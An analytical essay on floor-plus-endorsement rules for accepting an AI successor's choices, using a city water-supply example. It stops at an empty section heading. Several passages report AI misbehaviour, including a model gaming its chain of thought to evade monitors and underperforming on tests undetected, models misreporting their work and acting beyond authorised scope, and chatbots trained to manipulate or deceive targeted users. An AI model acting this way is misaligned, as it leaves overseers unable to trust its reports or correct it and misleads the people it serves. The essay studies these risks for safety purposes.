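# Do floor-plus-endorsement standards for AI successors inherit the flaws of both Pareto dominance and reflective endorsement?

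## The two standards and the rule that joins them

A floor-plus-endorsement standard is a rule for deciding whether to accept the choices of an AI system that has replaced an earlier decision-maker. The floor is a requirement that the new system do at least as well as the old one in a few respects, such as safety, which are named in advance. In every other respect, the new system may accept a loss in exchange for a gain if a suitable judge would approve the exchange after careful reflection. The rule combines two older standards, Pareto dominance and reflective endorsement. Critics say it keeps the weaknesses of both, while defenders say each half rules out bad choices that the other would allow.

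The predecessor is the earlier decision-maker, and the successor is the more capable AI that replaces it. People install a successor because they expect it to choose better, so they should expect it to choose differently. But a different choice may be an improvement the predecessor could not have found, a plain mistake, or the pursuit of an aim nobody wanted. These can look much alike to a reviewer who knows less than the successor does, which is why some such rule is needed.

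The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that humanity should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that revise their values in response to moral argument. The conditions include strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming and a record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog also warns that people may not believe the AIs' moral answers if these differ from what they already believe. Reviewers who accept only familiar answers therefore lose much of the benefit of a better decision-maker, but they are no longer reviewing if they accept every answer.

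Suppose a city's water supply passes from an older control system to a more capable AI. The city scores each way of running the supply from 0 to 100 on water safety, staff override (how well human staff can overrule the system), cost performance and river health. The predecessor's scores are the baseline against which the city compares the successor's five proposals.

| | Water safety (protected) | Staff override (protected) | Cost performance | River health |
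|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| A | 92 | 80 | 65 | 50 |
| B | 90 | 80 | 50 | 75 |
| C | 89 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| D | 90 | 80 | 95 | 10 |
| E | 60 | 80 | 95 | 95 |

A protected dimension is one on which the city allows no loss against the baseline. The two here are water safety and staff override.

### Pareto dominance

One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Write a proposal as a list of scores $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and the baseline as $b = (b_1, \dots, b_n)$. Then $x$ dominates $b$, written $x \succ b$, when

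$$x_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad x_j > b_j \text{ for some } j.$$

Proposal A passes. It gains two points of water safety and five of cost performance, and it loses nothing.

The attraction of dominance is that nobody has to say how much one dimension is worth in units of another. Suppose that a reviewer adds up the scores after multiplying each by some positive weight. A's total beats the baseline's whatever the weights are, so people who disagree bitterly about the value of rivers can still agree about A. (They do have to agree that the list leaves out nothing important and that the scores are right.)

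Economists usually apply the Pareto criterion to people: a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In the water case, each entry in the list is a kind of value instead, and a change can pass either test and fail the other. A might save its money by closing a depot, which would hurt the depot's workers without lowering any score. A change could also suit every resident and still damage the river, if none of them cares much about it. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), a proposal for judging AI projects by their effect on human flourishing, sets a threshold for each dimension of flourishing and separately requires that no substantially affected group suffer an unacceptable loss. The entries can also be the different things that one person might come to want. As Kanwal and Tran (2026) explain in *Constructive Alignment*, Carroll and colleagues ask whether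 an AI's policy is at least as good as inaction under all of them.

Dominance gives no verdict on tradeoffs. Proposal B gives up ten points of cost performance for twenty-five of river health. With weights, the change in the total is $-10w_{\text{cost}} + 25w_{\text{river}}$, which is positive exactly when a point of river health is worth more than 0.4 of a point of cost performance. Dominance avoids that judgment by design, so neither B nor the baseline dominates the other. A city that accepts only dominating changes will refuse B because it has decided to treat "no verdict" as "no", even though the comparison didn't show B to be worse.

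Most engineers who use dominance know that it can't always settle a choice. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes it as usually a preliminary step, which discards options that are worse all round but isn't meant to determine what to do next. One of his examples is a simulation study of how far a donated liver should travel. The researchers compared hundreds of allocation policies on total deaths, regional fairness and other outcomes, dropped the dominated ones, and left the choice among the rest to the policy community.

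That remainder can vary widely. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both survive a dominance test, since each offers something that the other lacks. Other pairs are hard to rank because the options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal either. The standard check is the small improvement test. Suppose that a reviewer cannot rank B against the baseline, and B then gains one more point of river health, which makes it (90, 80, 50, 76). If B and the baseline had been equal, the improved B would now be better. If the reviewer still has no preference, the two were never equal. Some researchers take this as a reason to give up the single scale, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists partial orders, which leave some pairs unranked, among the alternatives to one utility function.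 So when neither option dominates, the proposal may be better than the baseline, worse, equal or incommensurable with it, and reviewers need something other than dominance to work out which.

### Reflective endorsement

Reflective endorsement is the approval that a specified evaluator would give after informed and careful reflection. Let $E(x) = 1$ if the evaluator would approve $x$ under those conditions and $E(x) = 0$ otherwise. The notation doesn't show that somebody has to choose the evaluator (a person, a council, a whole population), the facts it learns, how long it has to reflect, and who explains the options to it.

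Endorsement adds a verdict on tradeoffs. The city can put B in front of people who understand the consequences and see whether they would take it, without first writing down what a healthy river is worth. Reflection also corrects ignorance. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him, even though he asked for it, because he would have asked for box B if he had known more.

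Yudkowsky built the best-known proposal of this type on that thought. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further in one another's company. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement in an online reference work, idealises a person only by adding knowledge, arguments considered, and self-knowledge with some self-control. In one of its examples, a man who wants revenge on a rival family might change his mind after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time. "Coherent" refers to agreement among these idealised people. An AI following CEV would act only where their wishes largely coincide. For example, it would keep people from being turned into paperclips but would not choose their pizza toppings.

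Yudkowsky, however, wanted the initial process to be conservative about acting on an idealised self's approval and attentive to its disapproval. An idealised self may be so different from the present one that nobody alive can understand its reasons. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that humanity's remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If people's extrapolated wishes turned out too chaotic to read, the AI was to stop or call a programmer rather than guess.

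Kanwal and Tran instead use the person's actual later self as the judge, after a period of living with the AI. They write $\theta_T$ for the person's preferences at the end of that period, $T$, and $\tau$ for everything that happened along the way. A measure $D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T)$ is high when the later self would have preferred some readily available revision of that history, and an acceptable AI policy keeps it within a set tolerance. Unlike an imaginary judge, the later self will exist and can be asked, but its preferences will have formed while the person was living with the AI. Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will influence preferences whatever anyone does, and they make reflective endorsement one constraint among several, alongside limits on manipulation.

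Here, manipulation means winning endorsement by bypassing or distorting the evaluator's judgement. Drift means gradual change in the evaluator's values that earlier evaluators would not have accepted. Someone can cause drift deliberately, but it can also result from habit or circumstance.

### The combined rule

Let $P$ be the set of protected dimensions. A proposal meets the floor when $x_i \ge b_i$ for every $i$ in $P$. The combined rule is then: accept $x$ if and only if

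$$x \succ b, \quad \text{or} \quad x_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i \in P \text{ and } E(x) = 1.$$

A proposal that dominates the baseline loses nothing anywhere, so it also meets the floor. The rule can therefore be restated as "meet the floor, and then either dominate or win endorsement". The floor is a veto that no amount of endorsement can override, but a proposal that dominates the baseline needs no endorsement.

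Endorsement decides the outcome only in the endorsement zone, the set of choices that meet the floor but do not dominate the baseline. Apart from an exact copy of the baseline, every choice in the zone is worse than the baseline on at least one unprotected dimension, and it need not be better on any other. For example, a plan scoring (90, 80, 55, 45) is worse than the predecessor on cost and the river and better on nothing, but it still meets the floor, so only the evaluator's refusal would exclude it.

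Others have proposed similar rules. *Optimising for Flourishing* requires a positive overall return and also that no material dimension fall below a pre-agreed threshold, because a simple total would let large gains in productivity hide serious damage elsewhere. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) trains AI agents on corrected versions of their own failures. Candidate corrections must first reach minimum scores on three measures. The method then discards any candidate that another dominates and uses a weighted score to choose among the rest. Both schemes settle the remaining tradeoffs with a formula, whereas the combined rule leaves them to an evaluator. Unlike the combined rule, neither scheme ties its minimums to what a predecessor achieved.

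The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closer in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He considered giving an AI the goal of choosing, from the acts that are morally permissible for it, one that humanity's CEV would prefer. The AI was to shut itself down in a controlled way if the instruction proved to have no clear meaning or if moral realism (roughly, the view that there are objective moral truths) proved false. As in the combined rule, a constraint first limits the options, and idealised preference then determines the choice. But Bostrom's constraint is morality itself, and he saw that the influence left to humanity's wishes depends on which moral theory is true. Those wishes have plenty of scope if morality only requires an agent to respect a few basic limits, but they may have none if the only permissible act is the one with the best consequences. For example, Bostrom notes that an AI maximising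 pleasure over suffering might well convert everything within reach, including people, into something that produces pleasure more efficiently. A floor at the predecessor's level can be applied without knowing the true moral theory, but it gives the predecessor's performance an authority that Bostrom never gave to any earlier decision-maker's record.

### The objection and the reply

To identify the rule's mistakes, we need to know which changes are good, so suppose that A, B and C are good, all things considered, and that D and E are bad. These judgments all follow from giving water safety a weight of ten and cost performance and river health a weight of one each. Staff override never changes, so its weight doesn't matter. Compared with the baseline, A gains 25 weighted points, B gains 15 and C gains 60, while D loses 5 and E loses 220. Nobody in the city knows these weights, which is why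 the city needs a rule. Accepting a bad change is a wrong admission, and rejecting a good one is a wrong block.

The example also assumes that the evaluator would endorse all five proposals, but D and E only because of manipulation. "Endorsed" here means approved by the city's procedure, because the city can act only on the verdict that procedure returns, even though approval obtained through manipulation may not be reflective endorsement at all.

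There seems to be no standard source for either the objection to the combined rule or the reply. The closest discussion is an exchange in the comments under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 24* (2015), a reading-group post on Bostrom's moral proposals, and it concerns only the idea of a floor. A commenter called rlsj wanted a moral code for AI that would rule out some goals and recommend none. Vaniver replied that almost any act harms somebody eventually and that some good things are worth the harm they cause, so a flat ban on harm would leave the AI unable to do anything.

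The objection is that the combined rule limits where each standard applies but fixes neither, so it still wrongly blocks some changes at the floor and wrongly admits others in the endorsement zone. When a change lowers a protected dimension, the floor blocks it however small the loss and however large the gain elsewhere, just as a demand for dominance would. When a change lowers only unprotected dimensions, the outcome depends on endorsement, and a successor clever enough to outdo its predecessor may also be clever enough to manipulate the evaluator, or to stay around while the evaluator's values drift towards approval. Applying the rule repeatedly could make these errors worse, whether the baseline stays at the first predecessor's level or moves to that of each accepted successor.

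Defenders reply that a flaw in one test matters only where the other test fails to make up for it. Dominance alone cannot approve any tradeoff, but endorsement can approve one where the protected dimensions are safe. Judges can be persuaded to endorse anything, but the floor rules out the most dangerous changes, such as a fall in water safety, however persuasive the case for them. A harmful change that would reduce something the city has protected must pass a comparison of scores as well as a judgement, and misleading the judge does not change the scores.

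## What a floor at the predecessor's level protects and what it blocks

It is harder to change a comparison of scores through persuasion than to sway a judge, but before the city can compare scores, it must choose which dimensions to protect, decide what level counts as the baseline, and measure both systems. A mistake at any of these steps can let a bad change through or keep a good one out.

### Choosing and measuring what to protect

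The floor protects only the dimensions the city lists. Proposal D cuts river health from 50 to 10 and still meets the floor, because river health is not on the list. If the city added it, D would fail. If the city also added cost performance, B would fail too, leaving only A. Protecting every dimension is equivalent to requiring Pareto dominance, except that an exact copy of the baseline would also pass. If the city protected no dimensions, every tradeoff would be left to endorsement. How closely the combined rule resembles Pareto dominance or reflective endorsement therefore depends on the list.

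A model can dominate its predecessor on a short list of measures but not on a longer one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol on two measures: handling unsafe requests safely and not refusing harmless ones. It also reports a fall in monitorability, which is how easily overseers can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Astra had more control over that text than Sol and was less likely to put anything incriminating in it. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected.

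A strict floor on monitorability would have stopped the release. That might have been a mistake, since Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehaviour in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But a model that hides its misbehaviour better may also draw fewer flags. Some dimensions deserve protection because people need them to believe the scores on the others.

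A strict floor is very sensitive to measurement errors, which occur even when the measurements are honest. Suppose a successor is exactly as good as its predecessor on five protected dimensions, and each measured difference is as likely to come out slightly too low as slightly too high. The successor has an even chance of passing on each dimension and, if the errors are independent, a 1 in 32 chance of passing on all five. Measurements that come out too high will also sometimes let through a slightly worse successor.

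Repeating the measurements reduces random error, but it doesn't help if the successor behaves differently during tests. When OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, it reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so a new model with the same scores as the old one may be less safe. A successor may be able to change its scores directly, even though defenders are right that misleading the judge does not change them.

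### The price of one point

Proposal C fails the floor because it scores 89 for water safety against a baseline of 90. In exchange for that point, it offers thirty points of cost performance and forty of river health. Let $w$ be the value of one point of water safety, measured in points of cost or river health. C is an improvement when

$$-w + 30 + 40 > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } w < 70.$$

The example sets $w$ at ten, so C is better than the baseline by 60 weighted points and rejecting it is a wrong block. Someone who valued one point of water safety above 70 points of the other two could reasonably reject C. But C would still fail the floor if its gains were ten or a hundred times as large (supposing the scales went that high). No finite value of $w$ gives the same verdicts, so a strict floor gives unlimited weight to any drop below the baseline on a protected dimension.

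If the successor can deliver 92 points of water safety, the city may accept 91 in return for lower bills, or 90 for even lower bills. The floor allows both trades but forbids dropping to 89, however much bills would fall. That would make sense if something important happened at 90, such as bacteria surviving the treatment below that level, but 90 may only be the level the old system happened to reach.

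The floor also rejects C and E alike, though C gives up one point of safety and E gives up thirty. Defenders can answer that a line with no exceptions is easy to enforce, whereas a reviewer who allows one small sacrifice will soon have to consider another. That is a good reason to have a line, but it doesn't show that the line belongs at the predecessor's score. The city could instead allow small losses, or let very large gains elsewhere make up for a loss of safety. Either rule could let C through with suitable numbers, but someone would then have to defend those numbers.

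### Relative and absolute floors

A floor at the predecessor's level is relative, so it is only as good as the predecessor. Suppose the old system scored 60 for water safety because it let lead into the pipes. A successor that also scores 60 meets the floor and may keep letting lead in, because the floor doesn't require anyone to check whether 60 was acceptable.

A floor at the predecessor's level can also protect the predecessor's injustices as firmly as its benefits. Suppose the old system gave one wealthy district far better water pressure than the rest of the city, and the city sets the floor at the service each district already receives. The successor then can't even out the pressure if that means reducing the wealthy district's.

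An absolute floor is a minimum that people set without reference to the predecessor. If the city requires 85 for water safety, C passes with 89 and the lead-contaminated system fails with 60. An absolute floor leads to a different mistake when the predecessor is bad. A floor of 85 would reject a successor that raises water safety from 60 to 80, leaving the city with the worse water unless it has a third option. A relative floor would accept that improvement on the protected dimension.

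OpenAI faced a choice of this kind in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes both an absolute and a relative failure. The model did not meet OpenAI's own standards in tests of alignment, meaning how well it does what people intend, and it deceived people more than its predecessor did. It sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done, and it continued tasks without asking the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

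Jain's explanation, however, was in absolute terms. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it told users about its work. Jain added that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. These comments don't make clear whether OpenAI based the bar on the earlier model's performance.

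The model had improved in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* mentions progress on "model laziness", the habit of stopping before finishing a task. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI therefore turned down a tradeoff, and either type of floor could explain that.

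OpenAI's other releases suggest that it probably did not apply a strict relative floor. It had already released GPT-6 Astra despite the fall in monitorability. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi, describes the new model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI also found that the model had become easier to jailbreak, or trick into breaking its rules with clever prompts, and tightened its refusals in response. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company was still investigating the omissions.

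Leaving out obstacles is a failure of honest reporting, and such failures were one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. A strict floor at GPT-6 Astra's level on that measure would have blocked GPT-6.2 as well. The pattern better fits an absolute bar, or an overall judgement that tolerates a small enough loss on one safety measure. So the shelving shows a developer giving up a more capable model for safety, but it is weak evidence that anyone uses the floor in the combined rule.

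### Changes that might cause a loss

So far, the city has known what each proposal would do. In practice, it can't be certain that any change to a water system will leave safety untouched, even if the change only replaces a pump. A floor that demands certainty therefore blocks nearly everything. (Keeping the predecessor passes automatically, however likely the old pumps are to fail, because the city is comparing the predecessor with itself.)

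The obvious remedy is a threshold. Suppose the city accepts a change if the probability of a loss of water safety is below 5 per cent. The successor proposes a new pump controller and a new dosing schedule, each of which carries an independent 3 per cent risk, and each passes. But the probability that at least one of them causes a loss is

$$1 - (1 - 0.03)^2 = 0.0591,$$

or 5.91 per cent, so the two together fail. The city has permitted each change and forbidden the pair. A successor that wants both can simply submit them separately.

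The same problem arises for moral theories that hold that nothing can outweigh one particular consideration. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) discusses a rule against intentionally killing the innocent. Suppose a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. You know only the probability that he is innocent rather than intending the deaths. If any chance of innocence forbids shooting, the rule forbids far too much. If shooting is permissible when that chance is low enough, then with two such skiers, each shooting may be permissible considered separately, while shooting both is forbidden because the chance that at least one is innocent is too high.

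Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, generalized the difficulty into an argument against absolute priority. If a priority applies only when a loss is certain, it will hardly ever apply. If it applies to every possible loss, however unlikely, it becomes absurdly demanding. If it applies only above some threshold probability of loss, two acts can each be permissible but impermissible together. All three problems apply to a strict floor, because it gives protected dimensions absolute priority at the baseline.

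In *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008), Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith that a moral constraint of this kind protects individuals and that we shouldn't add up the risks to different people. If shooting each skier is permissible on the evidence, so is shooting both, and this removes the puzzle. The reply works for the city if the pump controller serves one side of town and the dosing schedule the other, since no resident then faces more than a 3 per cent risk. But if both changes affect the same reservoir, every resident who drinks from it faces the full 5.91 per cent risk.

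By contrast, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* that absolutists can handle risk with ordinary expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. One way to apply this to the water supply is to cap the value of the lesser goods. Suppose that all possible gains from lower costs and better river health are worth at most 200 units, and that a fall in water safety below the baseline is a loss of 10,000 units. No gain in the lesser goods could then justify a certain fall. But a 0.5 per cent risk of a fall is an expected loss of only 50 units, so a gain of 70 units would justify it.

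This also deals with a fault in the threshold that is unrelated to pairs. A 5 per cent threshold admits a 4 per cent chance of poisoning the whole city and blocks a 6 per cent chance of losing a single point, because it depends only on how likely a loss is. Expected utility can also account for how large the loss is. But it requires the city to assign numbers to safety, cost and the river, and the city had liked the floor partly because it could avoid doing that.

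### When everyone would accept the loss

The floor rejects C even if every resident understands it and prefers it to the baseline. Kaplow and Shavell (2001) proved a general result about such conflicts in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*. If a criterion for judging policies gives weight to anything besides how well off people are, then in some cases it ranks one policy above another that would make everyone better off.

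The proof starts with two outcomes, $x$ and $y$, where each person is as well off in one as in the other. If the criterion counts only welfare, it must rank them equally. Suppose instead that it ranks $x$ above $y$ because of something else, such as fairness. If everyone in $y$ then receives a tiny sum of money, everyone is better off in the resulting outcome, $y'$, than in $x$. But if the sum is small enough, the criterion still ranks $x$ above $y'$.

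The proof assumes that there is some good, such as money, that everyone wants more of, and that the criterion is continuous, so a sufficiently small change in the amount of that good can't reverse a definite ranking. The legal scholar Howard Chang challenged the continuity assumption in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), a response to an earlier version of the argument. Someone could count fairness only when people's preferences conflict. This criterion would never go against a unanimous preference, but it would be discontinuous, because fairness would suddenly stop counting when the last person agreed.

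A strict floor isn't continuous either, because its verdict changes as soon as the score drops below 90, so Kaplow and Shavell's proof doesn't directly apply to it. The floor still violates the Pareto principle, since it rules out C even though everyone prefers C. It is also more rigid than many of the criteria that the theorem covers. A continuous criterion that gives fairness limited weight will allow the policy everyone prefers if the welfare gain is large enough, but the floor rules out C however large the gain is.

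How much this matters depends on why the city protects a dimension. If water safety matters only because unsafe water harms residents, and every resident knowingly prefers C, then the floor is almost certainly in the wrong place. But "every resident" excludes people not yet born, who will drink the same water, and a floor may be the only part of the rule that protects them. Staff override is different because the city wants it partly in case the successor turns out to be untrustworthy. An untrustworthy successor may have helped form the preferences on which everyone now agrees, and in that case a floor is useful only if it can overrule a unanimous wish.

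### A veto for each person

The city could instead apply its floor to each resident, accepting a change only if nobody is worse off in their own judgment. This floor cannot reject a change that everyone prefers. But it gives every resident a veto, including those who wish others harm.

Suppose the successor saves the city 100 units of money to share among its households, and one household resents its neighbours. It judges any outcome by its own gain minus the total gain of everyone else. If it receives $h$, the others receive $100 - h$ between them, and it is no worse off only when

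$$h - (100 - h) \ge 0, \quad \text{that is, when } h \ge 50.$$

It can therefore hold out for half the savings, however many neighbours it has. If two households feel this way, they take all the savings between them. If three do, no division of the savings passes, because each would need at least half.

Those households would at least accept some offer. But a resident might believe that a certain family deserves punishment, and think it worse for an AI to run the water supply without punishing them than for the city to keep the old system. The family would rather keep the old system than be punished. No plan that has the successor running the supply can satisfy both, so none can pass. Two people with conflicting preferences like these can block every such plan in a city of any size, however good the plans are for everyone else.

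Careful reflection might remove such hostility, but it would have to do so in every person, since one exception is enough to block a plan, and some people hold beliefs about punishment as a basic part of their morality. Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. The city could also measure changes in each person's health, safety and income rather than asking how they feel about the outcome, which is closer to the limit on losses to affected groups in *Optimising for Flourishing*. The resentful household would then lose its veto, since its neighbours' good fortune doesn't damage its health or income. Both remedies require somebody to decide which complaints count. Shrinking the group that holds vetoes until some plan passes would avoid that decision, but it would leave the people outside the group with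 no protection.

### Whether the present deserves protection

Most of these objections assume that the predecessor's level has no importance in itself. In *Rescuing Conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) argued that we have a reason to keep existing valuable things even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. Someone who would swap any painting or old building for a slightly better one treats them as mere containers of value and doesn't really value any of them. Cohen thought a large enough gain could outweigh this reason, and he did not extend it to injustice.

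Cohen's argument supports a bias in favour of what exists, but it is a poor fit for the floor. He was defending particular things, whereas the floor protects a score of 90, which the successor could keep while replacing every pipe, reservoir and member of staff. The best candidate for Cohen's protection in the example is the river, which the city has left off its list and which D would ruin. His bias also gives existing value great weight but allows it to be outweighed, while a strict floor allows no drop below 90, however large the gains elsewhere.

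*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to detect status quo bias, an unjustified preference for the present state of things. If people think that both raising and lowering some quantity would be bad, they should be able to explain why the present level is the best one. If they can't, there is reason to suspect that they are biased.

The city's choice can depend on which option comes first. Suppose the old system had been C, with 89 for water safety and 90 for both cost performance and river health. The successor offers to raise water safety to 90 by cutting cost performance to 60 and river health to 50. This meets the floor, so the evaluator decides, and a sensible evaluator would refuse to give up seventy points elsewhere to gain one in water safety. The city therefore keeps C, although it rejected C in the original example, where the two options were the same and only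 their order differed.

Someone can defend the floor without thinking that 90 is the ideal level of water safety. Bostrom and Ord accept that the costs of a transition and the risks of an unfamiliar state can be good reasons to keep the current one. The city has years of experience with the old system, while C's scores are forecasts, perhaps made with the successor's help. This is a good reply if the forecasts are doubtful, but it gives the city no reason to refuse C if the city trusts them and has already counted the cost of the change.

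Bentham's Bulldog goes much further in arguing against protecting the present, on the grounds that present values are probably wrong in serious ways. Past societies practised systematic discrimination, launched unnecessary wars and approved of torture, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid large moral errors. If any of them had made its own values a permanent minimum, we would be living with the result today. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that people today may neglect the suffering of wild animals and of future digital minds. People also readily make the moral changes they don't much mind, so the errors left for an AI to correct will tend to be the ones they most want to keep. A human veto would then do the most damage where the AI's advice was most valuable.

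Bentham's Bulldog compares such a veto to letting a novice overrule the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The floor is a narrower restriction, closer to forbidding Carlsen ever to give up his queen. It would leave most of his moves alone and prevent any blunder that lost his queen, but it would also rule out every brilliant queen sacrifice. Anyone can see who won a chess game, but the city has no equivalent way to discover that a loss of water safety was worth it. It also may not know whether its successor is as good at its job as Carlsen is at chess.

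In the example, rejecting a proposal like C forgoes 60 weighted points, and rejecting one like E avoids a loss of 220. If the evaluator endorses everything, and every proposal that breaks the floor is like either C or E, the floor does more good than harm as long as more than about 21 per cent (60/280) of these proposals are like E. The conditions that Bentham's Bulldog sets for a handoff, such as strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, would lower the share of proposals like E, perhaps far enough that the floor would do more harm than good. But reviewers have to decide whether a particular successor meets those conditions before they can know that they no longer need the floor.

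Bentham's Bulldog also allows for limits that don't depend on the predecessor's level. One suggested compromise would give humans full control of the solar system while AIs direct the resources beyond it. If a handoff comes early, Bentham's Bulldog wants a legal process for people to take back control. This is close to an absolute floor on staff override. It would let the successor make sacrifices that its predecessor would have refused, as long as people could still remove it afterwards.

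## How endorsement of tradeoffs can be manipulated or drift

Proposals B and D both keep water safety at 90 and staff override at 80, so the floor gives no basis for choosing between them, and the evaluator has to decide. B gives up some cost performance for a healthier river, while D gives up 40 points of river health for 35 points of cost performance.

Let $r$ be the value the evaluator puts on one point of river health, measured in points of cost performance. The evaluator approves B when $r > 0.4$, as before, and approves D when

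$$35 > 40r, \quad \text{that is, when } r < 0.875.$$

In the example, a point of river health is really worth one point of cost performance. An evaluator who sees this approves B, which dominance left undecided, and rejects D. The evaluator only has to say yes or no to each plan, so nobody has to write down the exchange rate.

But the evaluator only narrowly rejects D, so the successor needs to change little to win approval. It could shift the evaluator's values. If $r$ falls from 1 to 0.8, the evaluator approves both plans. It could also misstate the facts without changing those values. If the evaluator believes that D would leave river health at 20 instead of 10, D seems to gain five points overall, when in fact it loses five.

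An honest change of mind can look much like manipulated approval from outside. An evaluator might refuse B because it would raise bills, then hear that the river refills the city's wells, check this with a hydrologist, and approve. This evaluator responded to a true and relevant fact, and would have kept refusing if the hydrologist had denied it. Manipulated approval tends to come whether or not the claims behind it are true. Whether the city gets honest or manipulated approval depends on who evaluates, what they hear, how they reflect, and when they give their verdict.

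### Who endorses

One safeguard is to choose evaluators who are hard to persuade, but such people may be scarce. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

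Some of the human persuaders were elite debaters, including four world champions, who had helped choose the topics and had three weeks' notice. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the comparison group, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups who talked to humans. These changes from opposition to support matter more for the combined rule than the average shift, because the rule requires a yes or no.

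Knowing more about the issue protected participants only slightly. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among the more knowledgeable participants and 7.0 among the less knowledgeable. However, these were paid online volunteers, and a panel of water engineers judging a water plan might be harder to persuade.

An AI can also learn which evaluators to manipulate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. When only 2 per cent of users would reward encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background details and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper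 advice. The trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

No real people took part, so the experiment can't show how many evaluators are vulnerable in this way. But it does show that a vote can be swung even when the average rate of vulnerability is low. If 49 per cent of residents favour D and 51 per cent oppose it, persuading 2 per cent of residents to switch sides carries the vote. On a nine-member panel that leans five to four against D, persuading one member is enough.

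### What evaluators hear

Evaluators can't measure the river, so they depend on a briefing, and the successor may know more about its own plan than anyone else who could brief them. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and lost its lead over the debaters, who had by then trained against it.

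The number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75 per cent. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether participants thought their partner had made things up (correlation coefficient 0.05).

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that AI can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them.

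Many of the 48 per cent who changed sides probably heard good arguments that were new to them, so the AI didn't necessarily manipulate them. But if true and false claims persuade about equally well, the city can't infer from the evaluators' approval that the case for a plan was sound.

A briefing can also mislead without stating anything false. In another setting that Williams and colleagues built, a booking assistant learned to tell users it had booked their tickets when its software had failed. Sometimes it instead tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of its training, it stopped lying about bookings and turned to this kind of steering. A briefing on D could similarly dwell on families who can't pay their water bills and hardly mention the fish.

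Asking evaluators whether they understood the briefing is a weak test of their understanding. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, point out that people can find an explanation clear without understanding the subject, and that tailoring an explanation to its recipient can turn into persuasion. The city would learn more by asking evaluators to predict how D would affect the river in a dry summer and comparing their answers with an independent forecast.

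### How evaluators reflect

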